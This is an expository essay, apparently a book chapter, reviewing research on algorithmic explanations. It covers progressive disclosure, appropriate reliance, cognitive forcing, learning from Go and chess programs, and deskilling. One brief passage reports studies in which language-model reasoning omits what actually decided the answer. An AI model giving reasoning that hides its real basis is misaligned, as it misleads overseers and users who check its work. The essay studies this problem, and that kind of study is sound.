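The E-meter's errors had no consequences for its users. To study a case with higher stakes, Springer interviewed university advisers about software that predicted which students would not return the following autumn. The software used models with 60 features to rate each student's risk as low, moderate or high, and it listed the main factors behind each rating. The advisers had used other parts of the software for years but had not yet seen its predictions.

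The advisers tested the system on students they knew. They were eager to see the explanation when a rating surprised them, but the interviewer often had to prompt them to look when it matched their own opinion. One adviser expected a student to be at high risk, but the system gave a low rating. The explanation showed that the student came from abroad, which the adviser had overlooked, and the adviser then agreed with the rating.

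Another adviser agreed with a rating of moderate risk until the explanation listed a first-term grade average of 3.3. The adviser thought that the real figure might be 1.8 and that the software had mistakenly included grades from a previous college. If so, the explanation reduced the adviser's confidence by revealing a data error that anyone responsible for advising the student would need to know about.

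The advisers also wanted explanations to help them check what data the software used, partly because some had heard of algorithms that reinforced social bias. They also wanted advice on what to do, such as whether to send a student to tutoring. Springer argues that persuading users can conflict with helping them check a system, because a designer who wants to persuade may hide information that raises doubts, and someone checking the system needs that information. One adviser refused to explore the system without students' explicit consent to this use of their data, an objection that explaining the model would not resolve.

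### Progressive disclosure

As a remedy, Springer and Whittaker propose progressive disclosure, in which a system first shows a simple result and reveals more detail only when the user asks. Interface designers have long used the same idea to hide advanced controls from beginners. The idea came up in the interviews when a student pressed the button that revealed the highlighting, then asked whether she could press it again. She wanted "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does", but the E-meter had nothing more to show.

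In the proposed design, the E-meter at first shows only the gauge. When the user presses the button, a sentence explains that the rating combines the positive and negative weights of her words. A second press highlights a few words that strongly influenced the rating and that the model is confident about. A third shows the other words that affected the rating, and further presses bring up descriptions of the training data and the model.

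Springer and Whittaker apply the same idea to medicine. A patient's risk score would come with a short explanation in plain language. On request, the software would show the features that influenced the score most, then similar patients and what happened to them. Users who kept asking would get a tool for changing the patient's details and seeing how the predicted risk changed.

The proposal rests partly on theories of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel showed that people become exasperated when someone breaks such rules, for example by answering "How are you?" with a question about whether this refers to health, finances or peace of mind. Springer and Whittaker suggest that an explanation nobody asked for may have a similar effect, by making a satisfied user wonder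 what is wrong.

Springer reports a further experiment on when people find explanations useful, in which 53 people each used the E-meter twice. Three times in each session, they reported how far the gauge was from their own judgement. The software then paused their writing and highlighted their words until they chose to continue. They looked at the highlighting about 7% longer for each additional point of difference they had reported. They spent the most time on the first explanation, which was also the one they most often said improved their understanding. By the end, 52 of the 53 could correctly describe how the system worked.

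These results support offering explanations early and after surprises. However, the software showed the highlighting to everyone, so the experiment did not measure how often people would ask for it. People may also look longer because they are confused rather than learning.

Springer and Whittaker's 2020 paper, *Progressive Disclosure: When, Why, and How Do Users Want Algorithmic Transparency Information?*, combines the experiments with 74, 41 and 53 people and the 12 interviews. The four studies give reasons why progressive disclosure might work, but they do not test it as a finished design. Such a test would compare people who could reveal the explanation step by step with people who saw all of it at once and people who saw none. The button in the interviews came closest, but it had a single step and only six users.

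*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) tested this more directly. It compared short summaries with detailed explanations of the data a model learned from, and varied whether people saw the information all at once or in stages. People who got the detailed version in stages took in significantly more information than those who got summaries, and reported a similar mental workload. People who got all the detail at once did not consistently judge the AI system better than those who read only a summary. Presenting information in stages helped much more with detailed explanations than with summaries.

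Despite this result, a satisfied user has little reason to press the button under progressive disclosure, so she may never learn that the E-meter ignores context. Springer and Whittaker recommend simplified feedback at first partly because it hides errors that might undermine confidence, but they accept that designers need to correct users' false assumptions. They also say that where errors have serious consequences, the system must draw attention to them without waiting for the user to ask.

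Users' preferences are also a poor guide to how much a system should disclose. Participants in the 2026 experiment on training data explanations preferred the summaries because they found them easier to use, but this preference was not associated with better judgements of the AI system.

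## Whether acceptance is deserved: following right and wrong advice

Greater acceptance benefits users only if the outputs they accept are right. Suppose a doctor follows a diagnostic program more often because she has read its explanations. She will make more correct diagnoses if the extra advice she follows is right, and fewer if it is wrong.

Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Researchers usually grade each decision by its outcome, but *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes this from grading the person's strategy. A driver who always follows a navigation program that is right 95% of the time has a sensible strategy, even when it sends her into a traffic jam.

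### How acceptance affects accuracy

Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. A person who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones accepts both at the same rate. She is correct whenever she accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| Share of all advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.8 × 70% = 56% | 0.2 × 30% = 6% | 62% |
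| 85% | 0.8 × 85% = 68% | 0.2 × 15% = 3% | 71% |
| 100% | 0.8 × 100% = 80% | 0 | 80% |

An explanation that raised acceptance from 70% to 85% would therefore raise accuracy by nine points, even if it didn't help her tell which answers were wrong. A reassuring logo might raise accuracy in the same way. Her accuracy would be higher still if she accepted every answer, but then she would add nothing to the program.

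For the person and the program together to beat the program alone, she has to be selective. Let p be the share of advice that is right, R the share of right advice she rejects, and W the share of wrong advice she rejects. Their joint accuracy is

p(1 − R) + (1 − p)W.

This is greater than p only if (1 − p)W > pR, which means that

W / R > p / (1 − p).

When the program is right 80% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so she must reject wrong advice more than four times as often as right advice. If she rejects 10% of the right advice, she must reject more than 40% of the wrong advice. For a program that is right 95% of the time, the ratio rises to 19. Rejecting 10% of its right advice would lower her accuracy by 9.5 points, while catching all its errors would raise it by only 5.

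Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a system together do better than either does alone. When a question has more than two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice is not enough to achieve this, because the person still has to find the right answer.

### Explanations and agreement

Many early studies found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the programs in these studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with a program's help 74.6%, and the program alone 87.0%. The improvement could have come entirely from people agreeing with the program more often.

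Bansal and colleagues therefore used programs that were about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with a program that was right 84% of the time. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, where the program was right 65% of the time and people working alone about 67%. Some participants saw only the program's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Participants could earn a bonus, and in the review tasks part of it was available only to those who beat the program.

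People who saw the program's answer and confidence figure achieved complementary performance in all three tasks. On beer reviews they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people working alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any task, and on beer reviews people who saw them were right 88% of the time. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the program was right but less accurate when it was wrong about beer reviews or logic questions, so these effects largely cancelled out.

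Book reviews were an exception. When the program was wrong about a review, people who saw highlights supporting its answer were about 5 points more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the program's errors on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

Poor explanations are unlikely to explain the overall result, because explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy on reviews either. The researchers also tried showing people the argument for a second answer whenever the program was unsure. People then agreed with the program's uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

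### A readable model and its large errors

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model simple enough to show in full. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment.

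People who saw a model with only two features and its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom, because it did not account for how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment needs. People who could see the model's weights had the information to notice this, yet they corrected the inflated price less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then ran three more experiments to find out why, and the table covers all four.

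| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw the weights correct the error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the United States | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no with it |

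The numbers most likely distracted people from the apartment itself. The warning helped people whether or not they saw the weights, and it removed the difference between the two groups. The participants were members of the public using one small model, so a professional valuer might have reacted differently. The result still counts against the argument that transparency helps users catch mistakes, because the explanation was complete and accurate. The researchers used the weights to work out which apartments the model would misprice, which suggests that the same disclosure can be more useful to someone looking for faults than to someone trying to finish a task.

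People may even accept output that contains no information. In a 2017 experiment, Aaron Springer, Victoria Hollis and Steve Whittaker told participants that an algorithm was rating the mood of their writing. The ratings were random, but many participants found them fairly accurate. In *What Are You Hiding?* (2018), Springer and Whittaker cite this as a sign that a lack of transparency may lead users to accept random results. Telling participants that the ratings were random would surely have changed their minds, but a more ordinary explanation, such as highlighted words, might not have.

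### Making people think first

One response is to change when people see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely study each explanation and instead decide whether to follow the system based on a general impression of its competence. They tested a remedy called a "cognitive forcing function", which interrupts this habit at the moment of decision.

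They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

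| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Explanation with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals with wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance, but people who received wrong advice still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing also made people less accurate when the advice was right. A rough calculation from the table suggests that accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) makes the same criticism of forcing functions.

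The AI alone would have been right 75% of the time, well above any group's accuracy. To beat it, people would have had to correct wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they overrode right advice. With forcing, they corrected 27% of the wrong advice and overrode about 33% of the right.

Forcing had other drawbacks. The designs with which participants did best when the advice was wrong tended to be the ones they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose the design users liked most could end up with more overreliance. The benefits were also uneven. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, an increase that could be due to chance.

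### Making advice easier to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice people make by weighing effort against benefits, not as an unavoidable bias. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to check it.

Suppose, for example, that a correct answer earns 50 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. A check that always leads to the right answer gains a person 50 cents in one case out of five, so it is worth at most 10 cents of effort per question. If the AI were right 95% of the time, checking would be worth at most 2.5 cents. People may therefore have good reason to check a more accurate system less often, even though they will then miss a larger share of its errors.

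To test the idea, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not reduce overreliance. It did on the largest mazes, which measured 50 by 50 squares, because following a line takes far less effort than searching for a way out.

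The form of the explanation also mattered. Participants who got the same path as written directions ("left, up, right") overrelied about as much as those who saw no explanation. In another experiment, participants overrelied less when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents than when it was one cent.

The strongest result came from a version that turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who used this version followed wrong advice. However, the experimenters had designed every wrong answer to come with a path through a wall, so anyone who looked could see the error. A real system may give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and designers cannot highlight the flaw unless they already know where it is.

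Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations help people decide well only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare the maze to a class of mathematical problems that are very hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. When an explanation makes checking easy, even a system less accurate than its user can help her, because she can quickly accept its correct answers and spend her time on the rest. But an explanation may let her confirm one answer and not its opposite. If the question is whether a maze has any way out, a valid path proves that it does, but a path through a wall doesn't prove that it has none.

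In support, Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In their judgement, explanations made the answer checkable in five of these, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that people working with the system did better than either alone. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 did not. The remaining three did, but they also did so when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and the tasks also differed in other ways, such as how accurate the systems were.

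Fok and Weld's theory helps little with many of the decisions people most want explained. A judge who reads that a defendant's age and past arrests produced a high risk score cannot check whether the defendant will offend again, because that lies in the future. Fok and Weld accept that most tasks don't allow easy checking, whatever explanation is given.

They also hold that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for this purpose, since a valid path proves that the exit is right even if the AI found the exit in a different way. The highlighted path helps because it is evidence about the maze, and it would help just as much if it told the user nothing about the system. The best evidence that explanations improve decisions therefore partly supports something other than algorithmic transparency.

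### People and AI together, including language models

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to gain when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to lose when the AI was more accurate. This fits the arithmetic above, since a person who adjusts a better system's advice has many more chances to make it worse than to improve it. Adding an explanation to the AI's advice made no significant difference.

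The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved current language models. These models can write an explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affected 308 people who answered questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found with earlier systems. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. The result for sources fits Fok and Weld's theory, because a reader can open a source and look for the claim.

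*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra text did not make it more accurate. People were better at judging the answers when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model actually was. As in the experiments on beer reviews, accurate statements of confidence helped people more than longer explanations did.

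Checking a model by reading its step-by-step reasoning is not easy either. Mosh Levy, Zohar Elyoseph and Yoav Goldberg (2025) asked people which earlier step in such reasoning had influenced a later one. Participants answered correctly about 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Young's 2026 tests with planted hints showed that the reasoning may also omit what decided the answer. A reader can still check a step that stands on its own, such as a sum or a quotation, without knowing whether the model used it.

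### Can an explanation manipulate?

An explanation that makes people accept right and wrong advice alike persuades them without informing them. Some philosophers think disclosure can be manipulative even when every word of it is true.

*Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) discusses the philosopher Wang's argument about FICO, the credit score that over 90% of American lenders use. Consumers can find out that paying on time improves their score. According to Wang, they come to see doing so as a natural duty and the score as objective, and stop asking whether the system is fair. Lenders profit from such disciplined borrowers. Wang concludes that transparency exploits people's vulnerabilities and is therefore potentially manipulative.

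Klenk rejects this reasoning. People ordinarily treat norms as objective, and doing so is often useful, so it is odd to call this tendency a vulnerability. If the credit system is unfair, it was unfair before anyone described it. There is no evidence that keeping the score secret would lead people to challenge it. Borrowers may also benefit from knowing how to improve their scores.

He nevertheless agrees that transparency can be manipulative, for a different reason. On his account, someone manipulates a person by trying to influence them with a method that was not chosen in order to reveal reasons to them. This requires neither secrecy nor an intention to harm. For example, a company that explains its algorithm in a video is manipulating users if it chose a video only because it expected this to win their favour, even if the video is accurate. It is not manipulating them if it chose a video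 because people learn well from videos.

A drawback of this account is that a company that publishes a clear and useful explanation only because a regulator demands it could count as a manipulator, while one that sincerely publishes a confusing explanation would not. Most people would rather receive the clear explanation. Klenk softens the requirement by suggesting that the aim to reveal reasons need not be the company's only or main motive, as long as it reliably influences which method the company chooses. He leaves open whose motives count in a large organisation. He also offers no evidence on how often companies' disclosures are manipulative, so he establishes that transparency can manipulate, but not that it usually does.

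A company's motives are hard to observe, but the way it tests its explanations provides some evidence of them. If it tries ten versions and keeps the one that makes users accept the most recommendations, it has chosen the explanation for its effect on acceptance, which is what Klenk objects to. It could instead record how often users follow right and wrong recommendations with each version, and keep the one that best helps them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

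## Learning about the world from a system's inferences

Advocates of transparency hope that people will learn about a system's subject as well as how the system works. A person can make better decisions by following a system's advice and still know no more than before once the system is gone. But a nutrition app might teach her, for example, that avocados contain a lot of fat, which she can use when ordering at a restaurant without the app.

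For people to learn about the world from a system's inferences, the model must find a regularity that holds beyond its training data. An explanation must put the regularity in terms a person can use, and the person must apply it later without the system. Researchers can test each of these conditions. They can check a regularity against new data or, if it is supposed to be causal, change the cause and see whether the effect follows. They can test whether an explanation is usable by giving it to a person or program that lacks the knowledge. To measure what people have learned, researchers can test them without help before and after they see the explanations, using different cases each time, and compare their results with those of people who saw none.

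### Explanations with and without the answer

The clearest experiments use a simulated AI whose explanations the researchers know to be true, so they test only whether people take the knowledge in. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed people pairs of meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each of eight facts about food came up in three questions. People answered one question unaided, another with help, and a last one unaided again. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

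learning = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A rise from 50% correct to 75% therefore counts as 0.5. If the score fell, they divided by the starting score instead.

For some facts, people received only the feedback "Correct" or "Not quite" after answering. For others, they also received an explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat." For the rest, the simulated AI helped in one of three ways, each in a separate experiment.

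| Help from the simulated AI | People | Learning from this help | Learning from bare feedback | Learning from feedback with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation at once | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Answer and explanation after the person's own choice | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation without the answer | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers while it was available, but people learned significantly more than from feedback alone only when they got the explanation without the answer. A person who is told that avocados are fatty, but not which meal to pick, has to find the avocado and draw the conclusion herself. Gajos and Mamykina took the idea from a study of navigation aids, in which people found their way equally well with or without arrows showing them where to turn, but learned more without the arrows.

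They had expected people to learn when they made their own choice before seeing the AI's answer, a design that reduces overreliance. They suggest that this design may lead people to think harder about what they already know and then accept or reject the AI's answer without absorbing the explanation.

Different people took part in each experiment, and most of those who saw only explanations were paid workers, while most of the others were unpaid volunteers. This difference probably doesn't explain the result, because a replication with only volunteers confirmed it. However, sessions typically took about six minutes, so it is not known whether participants retained what they learned.

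In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) still show people the system's answer but change how it is explained. They argue that most explanations are "unilateral", meaning they justify the system's choice without considering what the reader already thinks. A contrastive explanation explains only the difference between the system's choice and the one the reader would probably have made.

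Suppose a program recommends swimming to someone with a sore knee who wants more stamina. A unilateral explanation might list stamina, muscle strength and low strain on the joints. If most people would have chosen running, which also builds stamina, a contrastive explanation would mention only that swimming puts less strain on the knee.

Buçinca and colleagues built software that recommends exercises, using one model to choose the exercise and another to predict what an average person would choose. The software then identifies where the two choices differ, and a language model explains the difference. In an online experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' own later decisions significantly more than unilateral explanations did, and decisions made with the AI's help were no less accurate.

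Contrasting the recommendation with a random alternative seemed to teach people less than contrasting it with the predicted one, but the difference was only marginally significant. Asking people for their own choice and using that as the contrast made no significant difference to learning, but it left them feeling less competent and autonomous. The experiment measured only short-term effects. Contrast may also not be enough by itself. The explanations in the nutrition experiments covered only the differences between the two meals, and people who saw these explanations alongside the answer still learned little.

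### What Go players learned from programs

Transparency would be more valuable if it taught people things nobody knew before, rather than facts anyone can look up, such as the fat content of an avocado. Board games are a good place to find new knowledge because programs play them far better than the best humans.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. Other professionals could study its moves but had to guess the reasons for them. In October 2017 players gained access to Leela Zero, an open-source program they could run themselves. It displayed candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) uses the period between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release to compare learning from a program's moves with learning from its reasoning.

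They analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. For each one, Leela Zero calculated

gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the player's move),

where V is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the program's move gives her a 55% chance and her own move 51%, the gap is 4 percentage points. The average was 3.5.

The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory but shrank markedly after the release of Leela Zero. As a comparison, Shin and colleagues looked at players doing South Korea's compulsory military service, who had little access to the programs. These players did not improve in the same way.

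The timing fits the idea that players needed to see the reasoning, but Leela Zero also gave them a strong opponent to practise against and an assessment of any position they chose, whereas AlphaGo had given them only a limited set of games. Players in the military lacked the software, but they also had little time to study and could enter at most one tournament a month. Leela Zero did not explain in words why a move was good, so players had to work this out from the estimates and continuations.

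It is also unclear how general the new knowledge was, because the improvement was confined to each player's first 50 moves. Opening positions are similar from game to game, so players could simply have memorised good replies that would not help later, when positions vary more. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also found the greatest improvement early in the game, along with closer agreement with the program's suggestions.

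Shin et al. (2023) found that professionals began to play more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and that these moves became associated with better decisions. The programs may have freed players from tradition and led them to explore, but players may also have copied some of the new moves from the programs.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players had to find the patterns in the programs' play themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such patterns directly from AlphaZero. It learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it may use ideas that people have never had.

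For each position, the activity inside AlphaZero's network is a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represented an idea as a direction, v, in this activity. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with a worse sequence it had also considered. They looked for the v with the smallest total size, Σ|vᵢ|, that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ is the activity along the preferred sequence and z⁻ is the activity along the worse one. A direction that is consistently stronger in the preferred sequence may represent something AlphaZero was trying to achieve. The researchers reversed the inequality to look for things it was trying to avoid. Minimising the total size of the entries in v sets many of them to zero, which helps to isolate one idea.

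To test whether a candidate idea could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know the idea, trained it on positions that illustrated the idea, and tested it on others. They kept only ideas that the earlier version lacked and could learn, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining ideas because they could reconstruct those ideas from patterns in human games about as well as from patterns in AlphaZero's games.

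Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining ideas. They studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, then attempted new puzzles. Nobody told them what the ideas were, and the researchers found the ideas hard to put into words.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where a pawn could attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but it draws the pawn forward and weakens the protection around the opponent's king, which makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later.

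| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's play | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% afterwards. Results improved for 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but their breakdown implies at least 0.3 if the ideas are treated as independent, so the evidence is weaker than their figure suggests.

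The study also had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. Researchers could check this by giving other grandmasters unrelated examples of AlphaZero's play before the second set of puzzles. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the second set but chose another.

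### Patterns in a person's own life

Patterns in everyday life are harder to check than a new chess idea, which a player can test by playing it. Hollis, Konrad and colleagues studied EmotiCal, the application whose diary entries Springer and Whittaker used to train the E-meter, in *What Does All This Data Mean for My Future Mood?* (2017). Users recorded their mood at least twice a day on a scale from −3 to +3. They also selected activities that had affected their mood, such as sleep, exercise or work, and rated how much each had helped or harmed it.

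After two weeks, the software fitted a linear regression to each user's records to estimate which of 14 kinds of activity influenced her mood. It then showed her a mood forecast for the next two days, along with suggested activities and how much each would raise her predicted mood.

The main comparison involved 36 people. Those who received forecasts and suggestions in the third week reported an average mood 0.50 points higher than in the first two weeks. The average fell by 0.06 points among those who only kept recording. The forecast group also became more aware of their emotions, according to a questionnaire, but the groups did not differ on a standard questionnaire about recent positive and negative feelings.

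These results are better evidence for planning enjoyable activities than for learning from the model. Hollis and colleagues measured mood while people were still using the system and did not test whether they could predict their moods without it. Half of the suggestions came from the regression, and the researchers picked the other half by hand, using questionnaires about participants' psychological needs and the activities they enjoyed. People who planned more of the hand-picked activities reported more success in improving their mood, but those who planned more of the regression's suggestions did not. Some participants who never saw a forecast also said they had discovered what affected their mood, so keeping records may have been enough.

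EmotiCal also presented correlations as causes. Suppose a user runs only on free, sunny mornings. The regression may attribute her good mood to running when it came from the free time or the weather, and the software would then predict the same improvement from a run in the rain after a late shift. To find out whether running helps, she would have to run on randomly chosen days and compare her mood on those days with her mood on the others.

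This problem was worse because the regression used people's own ratings of how much an activity had helped. If a user already believed that running cheered her up, she would probably rate it highly whenever she felt good afterwards. The estimate would then partly reflect her belief, and she might mistake it for independent confirmation.

Some patterns may have been due to chance. Two entries a day for two weeks make 28 entries, and a regression with 14 irrelevant factors would account for about 14/27, or 52%, of the variation in the entries by chance. EmotiCal's models accounted for an average of 50%. If that figure refers to the entries used to fit the models, it is unimpressive. However, many users probably recorded fewer kinds of activity, and the models were statistically significant on average. Hollis and colleagues also adjusted unusually small or large estimates before showing them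 to users, partly because they worried that small estimates would make the activities seem pointless. The adjustment may have motivated people, but it made the explanation less sound.

### Learning something false

People who learn from a faithful explanation of a mistaken model learn its mistakes, and they do not always resist them, even when the mistakes are about themselves. Springer and Whittaker describe research on KnowMe, a program that infers personality traits from social media posts. Users readily deferred to its assessments, and one said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am".

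Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute found in *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023) that people can learn false patterns from an AI and keep applying them after they stop using it. Participants in their experiments classified images in a simulated medical task, some with help from an AI that consistently made the same kind of error. Those who had been helped kept making that error when the help stopped. They had seen only the AI's recommendations, but an explanation that made the error sound reasonable could well have strengthened the effect.

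The simulated AI in the nutrition experiments was always right, so the experiments did not test how people respond to false explanations given without answers. If people learn more from such explanations because they think harder about them, they may also absorb false ones more thoroughly.

### Skills that fail to develop or fade

Using a system may also leave people less capable than if they had never used it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. During mathematics practice, one group used a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, another used a version designed with teachers to give hints instead of answers, and a third had no chatbot.

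The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. In an exam without help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Those who had used the hinting version did about as well as the group without AI. Withholding the answer therefore prevented most of the harm, but the large gain in practice scores did not carry over to the exam.

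Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) report a similar result for adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score higher than those who had it write the code. However, the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were more curious.

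Skills people already have can fade as well. Buçinca and colleagues cite accountants who had relied for years on a system for managing fixed assets, and whose decline in skill became apparent only after the system was discontinued. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of a similar decline among doctors in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). They compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI for other colonoscopies. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or other changes at the centres may have contributed.

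### When people learn

People seem to learn best when an explanation leaves them something to work out, but some benefit more than others. In the nutrition experiments, people who enjoy mental effort gained 0.388 from explanations without answers, compared with 0.255 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly when the explanation came as feedback on an answer they had already given. Feedback may therefore be fairer, but it requires someone to know the right answer.

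An explanation must also suit what the learner already knows. Grandmasters could learn from unexplained sequences of moves because they have spent their lives studying such sequences, but a beginner would probably have learned nothing from them. The contrastive explanations for exercise used a prediction about the average person, so they may have missed the particular mistakes of people who know much more or much less.

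Learners also need a way to check whether a pattern is true. Go and chess players can try a new idea in a game, although a single win proves little. An EmotiCal user who feels better after a run cannot tell whether the run was the reason, and a doctor who learns a false rule about patients may not discover the mistake for years.

Leaving out the answer might lead people to the wrong conclusion in harder tasks, though it did no visible harm in the nutrition experiments, where the explanation nearly gave the answer away. It also takes people more effort, which Buçinca and colleagues point out is often acceptable in education but may not be at work. A doctor reading an urgent scan needs the answer immediately, whereas a trainee reviewing last month's scans can try to work it out from the explanation.

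## How designers find that a predictive model has learned the wrong thing

Springer and Whittaker expect transparency to help designers find false patterns that a model has learned. Designers can remove such a pattern once they find it, whereas a person who learns it from the model can rarely change the model.

Designers usually test a model by setting aside part of the data, having the model predict the outcomes in it, and comparing the predictions with what happened. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that people ask for explanations when the score from such a test leaves out something they care about. For example, an employer may want hiring software to choose productive people ethically and legally, but ethics and legality are hard to express as a number for the software to maximise.

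A model that scores well can still be wrong in two ways. It may have the wrong objective and accurately predict something other than what its designers want to know. Or it may have the right objective but use a pattern that will not hold once people rely on the model. Tests often miss the second problem because, as Lipton notes, designers typically split one dataset at random into training and test cases. An accidental pattern in the training cases is then likely to appear in the test cases too, and a model that uses it gets a higher score.

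### A pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

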